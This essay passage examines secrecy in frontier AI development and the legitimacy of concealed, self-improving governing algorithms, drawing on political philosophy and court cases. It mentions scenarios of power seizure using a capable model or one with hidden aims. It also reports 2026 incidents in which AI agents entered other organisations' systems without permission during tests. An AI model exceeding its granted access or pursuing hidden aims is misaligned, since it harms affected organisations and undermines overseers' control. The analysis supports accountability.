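If progress did compound, power could shift without anyone planning it. Governments might come to depend on the company's systems for military planning or intelligence analysis, and the company's advice might gradually displace the judgement of elected institutions. Somebody could also seize power deliberately. Traditional coups need many people, any of whom can refuse or talk. An executive with a few trusted researchers and a sufficiently capable model might need far fewer accomplices. (In another version of the scenario, the model has a secret loyalty or hidden aims of its own.)

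Power is harder to hide once somebody uses it, because cyberattacks and political campaigns have targets who may notice them. In the incidents of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, publicly reported an attack on its systems before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. But according to Hamit, the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Competition also limits what secrecy can achieve, because a developer only a few months ahead of its rivals cannot rely on a hidden lead for long.

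### Could a self-improvement programme stay hidden?

Outsiders can detect large AI projects because data centres are visible from the air and draw enough electricity for grid operators to notice. From these signs they can estimate how much computing power a company has, but they can't tell whether the chips are answering customers' questions or running research agents. When the share of OpenAI's research computing devoted to coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, the public learned of it because OpenAI published the figure.

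Stix and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion could come almost entirely from better software, with no unusual hardware purchases to alert outsiders. But if the need to run experiments limited progress, a company would need many more chips, and suppliers and investors would see the orders.

Raising money makes secrecy harder because investors want to know what they are paying for. The company could keep selling older models and hold back its best one, but it would earn less from them if rivals released better models. It could also show the hidden model to a few investors in confidence. This would make the secret shallower by Pozen's measures because it would add a new kind of insider, although investors have a financial interest in keeping quiet.

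People are the most obvious risk to a secret. If each insider independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of telling a journalist, a secret that 1,000 people share has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting six months, while a secret among ten people has about a 95 per cent chance. Real insiders do not act independently, because one person's decision to speak may encourage others, and a carefully chosen group of ten may be more loyal than average. Even so, the number of insiders greatly affects how long a secret is likely to last.

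AI workers could reduce the number of people a secret project needs. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, compares a future project with Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, and Maven, its work on military drone footage. Google's staff protested against both after they became public in 2018. Kokotajlo expects that a company whose AI does most of the research would need fewer people than those projects did. AI workers also have no life outside the company and no contacts in the press, and their employer can record everything they write and delete their memory.

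However, an AI agent with wide permissions can expose a secret project by accident, and a company that runs more agents should expect more accidents. Anthropic told the public about its internal research model because that model had entered another company's systems. Former researchers could also reveal the project. A company that replaced hundreds of them with AI would have to explain their departure or find them other work, and they would know roughly what their old teams had been trying to do.

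Kokotajlo acknowledges that some kinds of training would be hard to conceal, such as continuous learning from millions of customers. Otherwise he thinks secrecy would be feasible, and he estimates that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appears internally. This estimate is a guess, but OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before announcing it, which is within his range. Companies can therefore hide a specific advance for several months without extraordinary effort. Hiding one for several years would probably require a government's help, or a much smaller staff than any leading developer has today.

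### What the Manhattan Project hid, and from whom

The American programme that built the atomic bomb is the usual historical test of whether a large project can be kept secret. It employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making because managers told each of them about only a small part of the project. An AI company could do the same by separating its teams.

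Kokotajlo notes that the Manhattan Project's leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly because they feared that Congress would cut off its funding. They largely succeeded, although officials briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944. They failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project. According to the AI Futures Project essay, Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, took this as a sign of secret work, and wrote to Stalin about it.

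This history suggests that the people with the best claim to know a secret can be the least likely to learn of it. A hostile state could recruit spies and assign scientists to study the clues, while most members of Congress did not know there was anything to look for. The American public learned of the bomb in August 1945, after the attack on Hiroshima, too late to influence the decision to use it.

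An AI company lacks some of the Manhattan Project's advantages. It cannot censor newspapers or appeal to the patriotism of a country at war, and an employee can now publish a document worldwide in seconds. But the company wouldn't need to build secret cities. The comparison is closest for a government-backed project, because the state could classify the work and prosecute those who disclosed it.

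### The case for secrecy

Pozen lists four general reasons for governments to keep secrets. Secrecy denies information to adversaries, lets officials debate frankly, protects privacy and costs less than deciding document by document what to release. AI developers can make similar arguments, and the one about adversaries is stronger for them than for most companies because a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole product.

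METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warns that theft is hard to undo. Any model a company has trained can be stolen if security is weak, even if the company withdraws it from sale or stops its own staff using it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concedes that hiding a model's existence gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to look for something they haven't heard of. But it argues that the public deserves to know what precautions the company is taking, because the public bears the risk of theft, misuse by staff and misbehaving AI. METR asks companies to share their policies and dangerous findings, and accepts that some details should stay private.

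One argument for secrecy is that openness can intensify rivalry between developers. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is probably beneficial, but openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrives. A developer two years ahead can spend six months on safety and keep its lead, but one only two months ahead may skip any precaution that causes delay.

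Bostrom's argument supports hiding development methods much more than it supports hiding the existence of a development project. Capability is the difficult item on his list. Announcing that a model can do most AI research gives rivals no code, but it shows them that the goal is achievable and may persuade their investors to spend more. It also raises a national security concern, because a foreign government that learned how capable the model was might steal it or speed up its own programme.

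### Kokotajlo's case against training in secret

Kokotajlo once opposed openness for much the same reason as Bostrom, but changed his mind. He expects the developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to keep it secret for some months while using it to build more powerful systems. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

His first objection is that too few people would be looking for mistakes. A few dozen staff would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to act on. They would face questions such as whether the system should always be honest, and whether it should obey the company or the government if the two disagreed. A small, hurried team would be especially likely to miss faults that the system had learned to conceal. He estimates that outsiders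 could bring between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower to these problems.

He also worries that if the technical work succeeds, a few people would control an obedient system of unprecedented power, and even well-meaning ones might use it to avoid blame for earlier decisions. Kokotajlo predicts that they would bring in the White House, because a president who already knew about the project would be more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor than as a source of news. On Pozen's second measure, the secret would then look shallower than one known only to the company. But the newcomers would have been chosen for their interest in keeping the secret, so they would provide little independent scrutiny.

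Kokotajlo reversed his position because he now believes that rivals will race nearly as fast as they can whether or not a company announces its progress, and that China's government will probably learn of that progress through spying anyway. If both beliefs are right, secrecy keeps the public ignorant without slowing the race much.

These claims are most plausible for a rich state with an intelligence service. They are weaker for smaller companies and poorer governments, which can't easily steal what a developer keeps secret. A spy's report may also persuade fewer people than a public demonstration. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his conclusion and acknowledges that openness would let some dangerous people learn things sooner.

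He now proposes keeping the weights secret, so that terrorists could not use them, while telling the public what the best internal systems could do and how leaders were making the important decisions. Once a model reached a certain score, the company would start publishing its best internal results. The company would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it still used internally. It would also publish its argument that those models were safe, and employees could criticise that argument publicly without asking permission.

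This would turn what Scheppele calls a deep secret into a shallow one. Pozen's proposal that governments disclose the existence of secrets they cannot reveal has the same aim. Giving researchers access is probably the riskiest part. Ten thousand users could find many faults, but some might leak what they saw or use the model's answers to train a copy. The company could publish test results and its safety argument at much lower risk.

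### How long disclosure took in 2026

Nobody can count undiscovered secret programmes, but outsiders can measure how quickly developers reported their own failures. In 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during security tests.

| Event | When the developer knew | When those affected knew | When the public knew |
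|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems, 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics service, 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Claude models in three organisations' systems, from April | 24 July | 27 July for two; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July | 30 July |
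| Gemini in three companies' systems, May | Late July | No published date | 18 September |
| Incident involving a Meta model | Late July | No published date | August |

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives the dates of Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery. Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the incident before OpenAI, the developer. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and within a week Anthropic had found three incidents and begun to notify the organisations concerned. Anthropic disclosed the incidents quickly once it started looking, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months.

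The Gemini and Meta incidents occurred in tests by Irregular, an AI security company. Irregular told the developers about them in late July, according to Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google confirmed its three incidents only after a newspaper reported them. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew. It also argued that it did not need to make an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The model did stop by itself in each case, but outsiders cannot question failures that a developer decides not to publicize.

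Of the cases with full dates, the Medicare case took the longest to disclose. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified the government 84 days later, on 10 September. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence of access to individuals' personal information, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

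For the first 54 of those 84 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It found out on 11 August while reviewing old tests, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). The Australian government still didn't know for the remaining 30 days. During that time, on 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister and did not mention the incident. Better monitoring could have helped OpenAI discover the incident sooner, and a duty to report promptly could have shortened the 30-day delay that followed.

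The news then spread slowly inside the government too. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox for tips from the public, and Information Age reports that nobody at the agency saw the email for nearly 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, and Albanese told the public four days later. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

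By then, OpenAI had set deadlines for such disclosures. According to news reports in September, they were six business days for incidents ready to disclose and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. If the longer limit had applied from 11 August, the public would have known by 27 August. We cannot estimate from these five rows how long a typical incident stays hidden, because they include only incidents that somebody eventually disclosed.

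### What staff are free to say

When a company keeps a deep secret, its employees may be the only people who can tell outsiders that it exists. Their contracts usually forbid them to reveal confidential information, which is reasonable for trade secrets but can also cover evidence of danger. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had gone further: departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed, so it was itself a deep secret. It helped to protect other secrets because outsiders could mistake former employees' silence for satisfaction.

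Altman apologised, and OpenAI said that it would not take back anyone's vested shares. It removed the clause from its standard departure papers and released most former staff from it. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of leading AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these focus on illegal activity, and no law yet covered many of the risks they feared.

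The signatories asked companies to make four commitments. Companies would not enforce agreements that barred criticism about risks. They would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would let staff discuss risks publicly as long as staff protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The last commitment was the most demanding, because it would let an employee judge when the internal process had failed.

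Since then, companies have changed most in allowing criticism. Later in 2024, Anthropic promised not to use such clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns, and not to forbid them from revealing that a clause existed. California law now protects some staff who report serious risks. Employees have also continued to leave and speak publicly. In September 2026, according to ETV Bharat, Anthropic reported a fourth intrusion by one of its models after a researcher had resigned over safety, but the order of events does not prove that the resignation prompted the report.

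Freedom to criticise is less useful when the criticism depends on facts that remain confidential. A former employee may say that a company is reckless, but if she cannot describe the hidden model that alarmed her, outsiders have to decide whether to trust her. An anonymous channel to a regulator would help more, because she could give the details without publishing them. It would work best in a large company, because if only ten people knew about a programme, almost any detailed complaint would reveal its author.

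## The argument that governing power must be open to public judgement

Many political philosophers think that people who govern others owe the public good results and also the means to judge how they use their power. When an employee's disclosure allows outsiders to ask about a hidden system, the people who run it may reply that it works well and that the details are nobody else's business, an answer these philosophers would reject.

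### Five premises

The argument against concealed, self-improving systems has five premises:

1. Those who govern must keep their power within set limits and must have the right to hold it.
2. The public can enforce these conditions only if it can tell whether those who govern are meeting them.
3. The public can tell only if those who govern can explain their decisions and the tools they use.
4. A concealed core algorithm prevents that explanation.
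5. Self-improvement makes any earlier explanation out of date.

If all five are true, the public cannot enforce limits on anyone who governs through such a system, and their power lacks legitimacy.

The first three premises condense an argument from Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, a chapter in Sobel and Wall's *Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* (2024) and a later version of his 2022 essay on power. His "publicity requirement" requires that reasonably competent members of a community be able to determine whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. Premises 4 and 5, which Lazar does not state, apply his reasoning to secret and changing systems. His account of explanation conflicts with a broad reading of premise 4.

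Lazar goes further than premise 2 and claims that publicity is part of what legitimacy and authority are. He imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables at random, tells each one privately and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop, and she cannot prove she holds the office. In his view, the town tried to give her authority over you and failed, because authority depends partly on other people being able to know about it.

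The example is convincing about a person's right to give orders, but less convincing when the doubt is about software. A claimant can look up the law that created the benefits agency, but she cannot check whether the agency's software stays within that law.

### Publicity in Kant and Rawls

Immanuel Kant proposed an earlier publicity test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would defeat the action's purpose. For example, a ruler who plans to break his promises to other states whenever it suits him cannot announce this, because those states would avoid him or unite against him.

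Kant's test is hypothetical, so nobody has to publish anything. The benefits agency would pass if it could announce that it suspends suspicious claims and still catch the false ones. It would fail if its real principle were to suspend the claims of people who rarely complain. Kant also warned that passing the test does not prove an action just, because a ruler with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway.

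In the "well-ordered society" of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), citizens must accept the same principles of justice, actually know that others accept them, and know that their main institutions generally satisfy them. Premise 2 requires similar knowledge about whoever holds governing power, including a private company.

Lazar disagrees with Rawls about what the public should learn. Rawls wanted the state's coercive acts to be justifiable to citizens, but a justification shows only that an act was permissible, whereas an explanation shows how and why somebody did it. If the software had picked out a claim because of the claimant's surname, the agency could still justify a suspension by proving that the claim was false, but only an explanation would reveal the surname's role.

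### Whether good results are enough

Premise 1 rests on three values that Lazar calls democratic. If one person has power over another, the weaker person risks wrongful interference, which threatens individual liberty. The two are also in a hierarchy, which threatens their equality. And if a few people have power over everyone else, the society does not govern itself. Democratic authorisation and limits on power reduce these problems. Lazar's limits include rules that people know in advance, consistent treatment of similar cases, a chance to see the evidence and answer it, and a way to remove those who break the rules.

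The philosopher Richard Arneson rejects this starting point. In his 2003 defence of a purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy, he argues that a form of government is legitimate if it produces better results over time than any feasible alternative. On that view, a secret system that made better decisions than an open one would have the better claim to govern.

Lazar replies that people have a reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, simply because he is a dictator. He adds that illegitimate rulers are unlikely to use power wisely for long. Arneson could accept the second point, since it concerns results. But the first assumes that equality and self-government have value apart from their results. Arneson denies this, so the first point gives him no new reason to change his mind.

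In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher judges procedures by both their results and how they treat people, because either standard alone has odd implications. Judging only by results would let officials treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made verdicts more accurate, while judging only by the procedure could excuse a decision that would obviously be disastrous, as long as the hearing was respectful. His view allows that secrecy could be a real fault and that a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

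The best case for valuing results over explanation comes from medicine, where most patients would prefer a treatment that works better, even if nobody knows why, to one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that researchers can test treatments in trials, that patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, and that doctors and patients want the same thing. Governing systems often lack all three advantages. If a judge jails a defendant because software predicts that the defendant will be arrested again, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. A benefits agency that wants to recover money also has different interests from a claimant who needs the payment.

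Whether a decision is accurate is a separate question from whether someone has the right to make it. *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* argues that writers on automated decisions often confuse that right with fairness, accuracy, expertise, efficiency or public acceptance. A vendor may predict fraud better than any official and still have no right to decide who gets paid.

Even someone who agrees with Arneson needs to know the results. The benefits agency would have to publish how many honest claimants it suspended and let someone independent check the count. Rejecting premise 1 therefore weakens the demand for explanations but leaves a demand for evidence about outcomes, which a completely secret system could not meet either.

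### A committee that watches for the public

Most citizens will never inspect a governing AI system, and some systems would stop working if everyone could. Parliament could instead appoint a committee with security clearance to inspect them, an arrangement Lazar accepts. He argues that an army that uses AI in war should explain its decisions in a secure setting to representatives of the people it protects, but not to the enemy. Companies that fear people will game their algorithms can likewise, in his view, explain themselves to public representatives without telling the people who might cheat.

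In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson considered when this kind of secrecy is compatible with democracy. Citizens need information to hold officials to account, yet some policies that citizens want would fail if officials disclosed them. He argues that a secret is justifiable only if people decided to keep it through a process that was not itself secret. Parliament could openly debate whether the agency may hide its fraud model, for how long, and who should inspect it, but it could not do so if the model were a deep secret.

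A committee would still leave most citizens relying on other people's word. They could judge the committee by whether opposition members sit on it, whether it employs anyone who can test software, and whether it has ever objected to anything. If its members disagreed publicly, voters would also learn that something was in dispute, even without the details. If the committee only announced that all was well, voters could not tell whether it was inspecting carefully or neglecting its job.

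Premise 2 therefore needs a small correction. Either the public or representatives it can replace must be able to tell whether power stays within its limits.

### Human officials are opaque too

People often cannot explain their own decisions accurately. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski uses this to challenge the idea that opaque software makes government illegitimate. He cites research in which judges said they had considered a defendant's ties to the community, although the prosecutor's recommendation predicted their bail decisions. If judges give mistaken accounts of their own reasoning, he argues, it is unfair to compare real software with ideal judges.

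Chomanski imagines a queen who tries criminal cases and is sometimes hungry, biased or eager to please the nobles. A sage advises her but never explains the advice. Independent auditors find that the queen is more accurate with the sage's help. They later find that the sage alone is more accurate still, so the queen defers to the sage whenever the two disagree. Chomanski thinks we should accept the gain in accuracy despite the loss of reasons.

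But the example depends heavily on the auditors. They must have seen enough cases to measure the sage's accuracy, and everyone must have grounds to trust them. If the sage worked in secret and nobody could audit the verdicts, the queen's subjects would have no reason to prefer the sage's advice to a coin toss. The story therefore supports relying on an inscrutable adviser whose performance outsiders can check, but gives much less support for relying on a concealed one.

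Lazar also replies that institutions can explain decisions without knowing what officials were thinking. They can show which procedure officials followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they gave and whether they had authority to decide. Even when a judge's stated reasons are not the real cause of her decision, a higher court can overturn the decision if those reasons are bad, and lawyers can hold her to the same reasons in the next case. If a decision comes with only a score, lawyers can appeal only against the result.

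Chomanski's most important contribution is to weaken the conclusion. He argues that legitimacy comes in degrees and that incomprehensible decisions are a reason to think a government has lost some legitimacy, rather than proof that it has none. The government must then show that the system's benefits justify the loss. Lazar agrees that legitimacy and authority come in degrees.

The effect on legitimacy therefore depends on both the official and the system that replaces them. Replacing a careless official who invents reasons with accurate, well-audited software might reduce legitimacy only slightly, or even increase it. Legitimacy would fall far more if an official who answers questions and can correct mistakes were replaced by a system that nobody outside the vendor may examine. The five premises support calling this second change a serious loss, but they leave open whether some benefit could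 outweigh it.

### What secrecy prevents officials from explaining

Premise 4 is too strong if read broadly. Lazar thinks officials can meet the publicity requirement without explaining in technical detail how a complex model works. The public mainly needs to know about the rules, the evidence and the people responsible. The table shows how much of this the benefits agency could explain if the vendor kept the core algorithm secret.

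| What the public needs to know | What the agency could explain |
|---|---|
| Who authorised the system, and under what law | Everything, from the statute and the contract |
| Who chose the objective and the threshold | Most of it, if both organisations kept records |
| Which rule the system applies | The intended rule, though nobody outside could confirm that the code follows it |
| Which data trained the model | A list, though nobody outside could confirm that it was complete |
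| Whether similar claims receive similar scores | The results of tests, if outsiders may submit test claims |
| Whether a trivial change would reverse a decision | The results of tests, again only for the claims that outsiders try |
| Whether the system relies on causes or mere correlations | Very little |

The agency could therefore explain a good deal. Concealment mainly stops anyone else from checking the explanation, and a false explanation may sound as convincing as a true one. Explanations of the rule the system applies are the hardest to check. Lazar's example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which estimated people's debts by averaging their income over time. An examination of how the scheme made decisions showed that it was applying a rule it should not have used. Premise 4 is easier to defend if it claims only that the public has no good way to confirm what its governors say about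 the core when the core is secret from every independent inspector.

Danaher shows why ending the secrecy might not be enough. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so constrain how people can take part in them. He argues that legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both. He models this argument on David Estlund's about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best, which leaves everyone else subject to reasoning they may be unable to follow.

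Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse where software stores each item wherever there is space, so books may sit beside kitchen equipment. Workers understand that the aim is to save space and time, but they cannot find anything without the software's directions. Danaher fears that public institutions could gradually reach the same position through a series of changes that each seem sensible.

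He would not accept it if the benefits agency stated only its software's general purpose, such as finding claims that are likely to be false. Citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors that the system uses, though they do not need every technical detail. Publishing the core algorithm would end its secrecy, but the algorithm would still be complex and inscrutable. It would not help much if the engineers understood everything, because the public would then be living under rule by experts.

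Danaher identifies a loss that governments should take into account. Like Chomanski, he leaves them to weigh it against the gains, and he doesn't conclude that they should dismantle these systems. An understaffed tax office may catch many more evaders with an algorithm, and a carefully designed system may be less biased than the officials it replaces. Blocking such a system would harm everyone who depends on public services or suffers from official prejudice.

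### Reasons for single decisions

The agency might give each suspended claimant a reason for the suspension and keep everything else secret. This would help claimants correct mistakes, but the public would learn little about the system. Suppose that suspensions rose from 2 to 3 per cent of claims after a weekly update, and each of the 1,000 extra people suspended received a letter correctly stating that their reported income differed from their bank records. The letters would not explain the rise, because the same mismatches might have existed for months without leading to suspensions.

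Lazar therefore thinks that officials owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, and that explaining the system will often matter more than explaining each decision. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* slightly overstates his view when it summarises him as holding that the duty "is not about individual decision subjects", because he thinks officials owe those individuals an explanation too. He also allows that a high-stakes decision may need its own explanation.

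In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk finds a further problem with counterfactual explanations, a popular way of giving individuals reasons for decisions. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have to change for the decision to go the other way, such as having more money in the bank. Software can often produce one without revealing the model, which makes the method attractive to agencies that keep their models secret. The person can use the explanation to get what she wants, but she has to take the advice on trust, and it gives the state more power over how she lives.

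Pamuk's main example is child protection, where agencies already use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. If such a system told parents that to keep their child they must stop drinking, get psychiatric treatment or move house, they would have almost no choice but to obey and could not ask why a particular change mattered. There are usually several ways to reverse a decision, so whoever selects the advice also decides which part of the family's life must change. She adds that people who follow the advice make the system's predictions more accurate, which makes it harder to argue for reform.

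Human officials give such advice too, but parents can argue with a social worker and may persuade her that moving house would make things worse. An agency could keep some of this protection by offering several options and letting a person with authority approve others. Parents would then depend less on the system, but the public still wouldn't know whether it treats poor families fairly.

### Dependence on experts

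Full publication creates a different dependence, on technical experts. Pamuk argues that technical transparency gives far more power to AI experts, many of whom work for private companies, than to ordinary citizens or even officials. Voters cannot dismiss these experts, who decide which details matter and can obscure the rest. Chomanski makes a related point with the example of a town that invites everyone to a public meeting at a place they can reach only by helicopter, which most people cannot afford. A government that publishes a model's weights similarly gives citizens without technical training something they cannot use.

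Pamuk proposes that governments justify the whole decision system in terms that the public can understand and debate. They would explain how it distributes benefits and burdens, which politically chosen standards it follows, and who is responsible for it. For the benefits agency, this might mean stating how many wrongful suspensions it accepts for each false claim it stops, and which groups suffer most of those suspensions. Claimants could then object to that trade-off without understanding neural networks.

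Her example of a government failing to provide such a justification is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy. In March 2025 the department announced that an AI tool would review foreign students' social media for support of designated terrorist groups. According to news reports, it revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. The department at first referred to a 1952 immigration law and later only to a criminal-records check, and it gave the students no evidence. Because it did not explain how it used the tool, nobody outside the department could tell how many of the 1,400 decisions the tool had influenced. The case is evidence about government secrecy and has no known connection with self-improving algorithms.

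Revealing which phrases the tool flagged as suspicious would have helped students avoid them, but it would not have settled what should count as support for terrorism or whether losing a visa was a fair response. Pamuk is right that citizens could debate those questions without seeing any code.

They would still need experts to confirm that the software followed the answers. If the agency promised no more than 20 wrongful suspensions for every 1,000 correct ones, somebody would have to investigate a sample and publish the count. The public can reduce this dependence by letting rival experts, including some chosen by claimants, examine the same system. A secret core leaves the public dependent on the vendor's own experts.

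### Freezing the system

A simple answer to premise 5 is to stop the system from changing. The agency could freeze one version, explain it, use it for a fixed period and then explain the next. Engineers could go on improving a separate copy. The explanation would stay current because the system governing claimants would not change.

The benefits of freezing a model depend on how long inspection takes. If inspectors need four weeks to examine a model and the agency replaces it every week, each report describes a model that is already out of use. If the agency used each version for 13 weeks, inspectors could examine the next one before it started work, and they would have only four to examine each year. However, the model would adapt to new kinds of fraud later. A benefits agency could probably accept that delay, but a bank that faced new scams every day might not.

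The agency would have to freeze everything that affects decisions, including the model's weights and the software around it. Outsiders would also need evidence that the frozen version was the one in use. If the freeze is complete and outsiders have this evidence, premise 5 does not apply.

It is also too broad for systems that keep changing. A new model usually leaves the law, the contract and the responsible officials unchanged, so explanations of them remain correct, but a single update may invalidate an explanation of why the model scored one kind of claim highly. Governments could also explain and approve the update rule instead of every model. They might forbid any update that raises suspensions by more than a tenth unless a vote approves it. That rule would have stopped the rise from 2 to 3 per cent, but not an update that kept the total at 2 per cent and shifted suspensions from one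 group of claimants to another.

Lazar's comparison between authorisation and consent suggests how to treat such changes. Consent counts for little if people do not know what they are agreeing to, and they must be able to withdraw it. If parliament approves the system in January and the vendor has replaced most of its workings by June, members cannot sensibly decide whether to withdraw their approval unless somebody tells them what changed. Approving an update rule in advance can cover small, foreseeable changes. It gives much weaker authority to a system that may redesign the rule itself, because nobody knew what they were approving. (Whether the law requires a new approval is a separate question.)

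### Ten years without an error

Suppose the benefits agency keeps its system secret for ten years and the system never makes a mistake. Across 520 weekly models and 52 million scores, it suspends every false claim and no honest one. The agency gives no reasons, nobody outside the vendor has seen the core algorithm, and nobody yet knows that the record is perfect.

Several complaints against the system fail because no honest claimant has lost a payment and nobody whose payment stopped was entitled to it. Nobody can complain that it wrongly suspended payments to one group more often than another, because it made no wrongful suspensions. Lazar accepts that a person who receives a justified decision will often have no valid complaint about it.

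If the law gave a suspended claimant a right to see the evidence and answer it, she can still complain that the agency denied her that right, even though a hearing would not have changed the result. Honest claimants have a weaker complaint, that they had to live with a risk they could not assess. Lazar argues that people who don't know how others make decisions about them must take seriously the chance that the method is unreliable. The honest claimants' worry was reasonable, though it turned out to be unfounded.

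The public still has the strongest complaint. For ten years, citizens could not tell whether the agency was obeying the law, and they could not have corrected it if it had stopped. Lazar compares such a community to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Arneson would answer that citizens have nothing to regret if the agency's record is perfect. Anyone satisfied by this answer should reject premise 1, but the belief that citizens still lost something is a reason to keep it.

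Suppose that trustworthy auditors check every decision and publish the record. Citizens would then know the past results, and many would reasonably prefer this system to officials who make mistakes. But the record covers 520 different models and doesn't include next week's. The public has evidence that the update process is good, and must decide how far to rely on it.

As a rough calculation, suppose that every update has the same chance p of being faulty and that updates fail independently. The chance of 520 good updates in a row is then (1 − p)^520. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.6 per cent, so the record gives good grounds for rejecting any higher value of p. If p were 0.6 per cent, the chance of at least one faulty update in the next year would be about 26 per cent. The true value of p could be far smaller, but the perfect record alone cannot show that it is.

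A single frozen model with the same record would deserve more confidence. If auditors counted each of the 100,000 claimants only once, the same reasoning would rule out an error rate above about one in 33,000. The limit would be about one in 17 million if all 52 million scores were independent, but they are not, because the agency scores the same people every week. Either limit would hold only while new claims resembled the old ones. To become equally confident in the changing system, auditors would have to examine how the vendor tests and approves each update, which the vendor keeps secret.

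## What happened when governments used secret algorithms

People who lose money, work or liberty because of secret software can ask a court to make the government explain it. They have done so since at least 2012, in disputes over prison sentences, teachers' jobs, disability care and welfare debts. Most of the American cases rest on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Due process usually means a fair chance to contest the decision. European claimants have relied on privacy, data protection and open-government law.

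### Eric Loomis's prison sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that a two-feature rule later matched for accuracy, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and his risk scores, and sentenced him to a total of six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

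The vendor, then called Northpointe, treated the weights and the calculation as a trade secret. The report in Loomis's file showed his scores as bar charts and listed 21 questions with his answers, but it did not show how the scores were calculated. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether the program compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. He had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge and could check the answers in it, such as his 12 previous arrests. The justices also accepted the judge's later statement that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS.

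Loomis could check the answers used to calculate his score, but not the calculation. He could confirm that he had 12 arrests, for example, but not whether they had added one point or four. The judge's statement is also weak evidence, because he made it after Loomis had challenged the sentence and people often misreport their own reasons.

The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed being male raised his score, while the state thought the program compared men only with other men. The court approved the use of gender because it made the scores more accurate, but did not establish which account was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". Over her objection, the court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the program's history and accuracy.

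The ruling did bar Wisconsin judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it requires them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that the calculation is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about racial disparities. This warning may make a judge more cautious, but the judge still cannot use it to determine whether a particular score is too high or too low. COMPAS stayed secret, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

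### Teachers' jobs in Houston

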